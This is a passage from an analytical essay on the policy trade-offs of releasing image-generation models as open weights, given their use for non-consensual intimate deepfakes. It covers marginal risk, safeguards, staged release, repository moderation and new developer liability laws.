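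They reached a firmer view on NCII, finding "considerable marginal risk". People had made such pictures with Photoshop for years, and one Telegram bot had produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women before 2022. Open models added fine-tuning to a particular person, in a form that people with no expertise could reuse, and their safeguards were easy to get round.

Kapoor and colleagues thought it generally infeasible for governments to stop the models from spreading, because many of them run on a phone or laptop. They instead supported cracking down on models tailored for NCII and on the distribution of the images, which they considered both feasible and justified. Civitai's ban, a year later, was a large trial of cracking down on tailored models.

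The advice to crack down on tailored models is out of date in one respect. Image editors that can undress anyone from a single photograph are not tailored to a victim, and often not to nudity either, so such a crackdown would miss them. Suppliers of computing power for these editors matter more now than they did in early 2024.

The choice of baseline can also mislead. If each new open model only has to be no more than slightly worse than the last, every release will pass the test while the total harm keeps growing. Stable Diffusion had been freely available for two years when Flux was released, yet uploads of celebrity models to Civitai still jumped. A developer who reasoned that the harm was already possible would have missed that increase. The researchers also warn against the opposite mistake of assuming that closed models are safe without examining their safeguards, and Grok is the obvious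 example of that risk.

### Small obstacles

Kamachee and colleagues answer the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument by saying that a small obstacle stops many unskilled offenders, which in the formula means that d is well below 1.

The parallel with online piracy is imperfect. Someone who can't find a pirated film can buy the film legally, but there is no legal way to buy a fake nude of a classmate. A user who can't make one on a moderated platform might therefore search harder for an alternative than someone looking for a pirated film would. He might also give up more easily if he was acting on an impulse or a dare. The surveys of young people suggest that many use whatever an app store or search engine shows them, which is some evidence that they would give up more easily, but doesn't settle the question.

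Some of the benefits they describe don't depend on how many people give up trying to make deepfakes. When the well-known tools block requests for them, making them stays a marginal activity, and users get fewer sexual images they didn't ask for. A safeguard can also help in legal cases, because someone who had to bypass it can hardly claim to have made the image by accident.

Kamachee and his co-authors think early decisions matter most because the first widely available tool shapes what users expect and what other programmers build. The history of Stable Diffusion supports this view, since people stayed with version 1 and its add-ons after a filtered version appeared. The point applies less where such a tool already exists, as it now does for images and short videos. There, a safe new tool has to be better at ordinary tasks to draw people away.

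### The case for open release

People who favour open weights have reasons unrelated to deepfakes, such as privacy. A hosted editor receives every photograph it alters, and the logs that help a company catch abusers also contain everyone else's pictures. The surgeon who used DALL-E to show patients possible results would have had good reason to prefer a model running on the clinic's own computer.

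Scientists need a model's weights to study how it works, and they need the same model to stay available so that others can repeat their experiments. Kapoor and colleagues complain that companies regularly retire hosted models, as OpenAI has since done with DALL-E 2. Safety filters can also hinder legitimate research, such as simulations of online abuse. But the weights aren't always enough, because a developer can release a model and keep its training data secret.

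Artists have complained for years about filters that classify midwifery diagrams as pornography. With an open model, they can decide for themselves what to allow. Some adults also want to make sexual images of themselves or of consenting partners. Kamachee and colleagues note that this requires the same or nearly the same model abilities as making NCII, and that some countries probably protect consensual images as free expression.

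Open models help smaller companies compete. Kapoor and his co-authors estimated that the computing needed to train Meta's Llama 2 language models would have cost about $6 million at early 2024 prices. A small firm can adapt a finished model for a tiny fraction of that. But developers of open models usually don't see how people use them, which makes the models harder to improve. Open weights also don't reduce the market power of the few companies that make the chips.

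A company that hosts its own model decides alone what users may generate, and Midjourney's protection of Xi Jinping shows that it may decide for commercial reasons. Distrust of such control extends beyond supporters of open release. Casper and colleagues, who condemned what Stability AI did, also wrote that nobody should trust a handful of executives to look after far more powerful AI on everyone's behalf.

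Most of these substantial benefits don't require a model that can make nude images of real women. Shops that make product pictures and scientists who study diffusion would lose little if the developer had removed pornography from the training data, though artists who depict nudity would lose more. Open release gives users, but not the people they depict, more say over what a model may do.

### Between hosting and full release

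A developer can release a model in stages, beginning with a supervised test. Kamachee and colleagues also suggest letting outsiders fine-tune it on the developer's servers, so that staff can see what people try to train it to do before anyone can download it. This takes time, and it is harder for academics and small companies, who may have no servers to spare. It also doesn't help if nobody looks for abuse, as apparently happened with Stable Diffusion.

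Filtering the training data leaves users with a model that they can run in private and adapt to most purposes. But it also removes legitimate nudity and, without a correction like OpenAI's, upsets the balance between men and women. If developers instead wait until after training to remove the model's ability to make sexual images, most of its ordinary abilities stay intact, but users can usually undo this more easily than filtering.

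A more drastic option is to build narrower models. When a reader of Casper and colleagues' article suggested that image generators would be useful for illustrating slides and papers, a co-author replied that a model trained on scientific graphics could do that without learning from the whole internet. Such a model would be poor at making deepfakes, but also at nearly everything else. Another reader objected that broad technologies are the most valuable as well as the most dangerous.

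Repositories can refuse to host certain models, but doing so also excludes satire, fan art and other harmless uses of a likeness. They also need a way to identify those models. In May 2026 Kamachee and his co-authors searched Civitai and Hugging Face for seven words that often accompany abusive models, and found more than 29,000 results. But the words included "realistic" and "girl", and the researchers acknowledge that one such word in a name is weak evidence that a model is abusive. Deleting every match would remove many harmless portrait models, so people would have to check the results.

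Hugging Face has been reluctant to take on that work. According to Transformer, Hugging Face executives wrote in Teen Vogue that for deepfake pornography "responsibility lies with society as a whole". Society did also fail to stop people from making the files, but the answer is weak because the company can delete them.

Companies that host open models could screen requests without restricting downloads. Kapoor and colleagues point out that these companies know which models their customers use, so a developer could arrange monitoring with them. Screening would reduce privacy for people who use the image editors on Hugging Face and block some harmless erotic pictures, but anyone with a suitable computer could still run the models unmonitored. Undressing services would ignore any such arrangement unless the law or a supplier forced them to comply.

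Some laws now put pressure on developers directly. Since April 2025, the attorney general of Arkansas has been able to sue the provider or developer of an image generator used to make deepfakes if the generator lacked reasonable safeguards. A large company can respond by filtering its data and paying for tests. A university laboratory might decide not to release its model, which would deprive other researchers of it without removing existing copies of Stable Diffusion.
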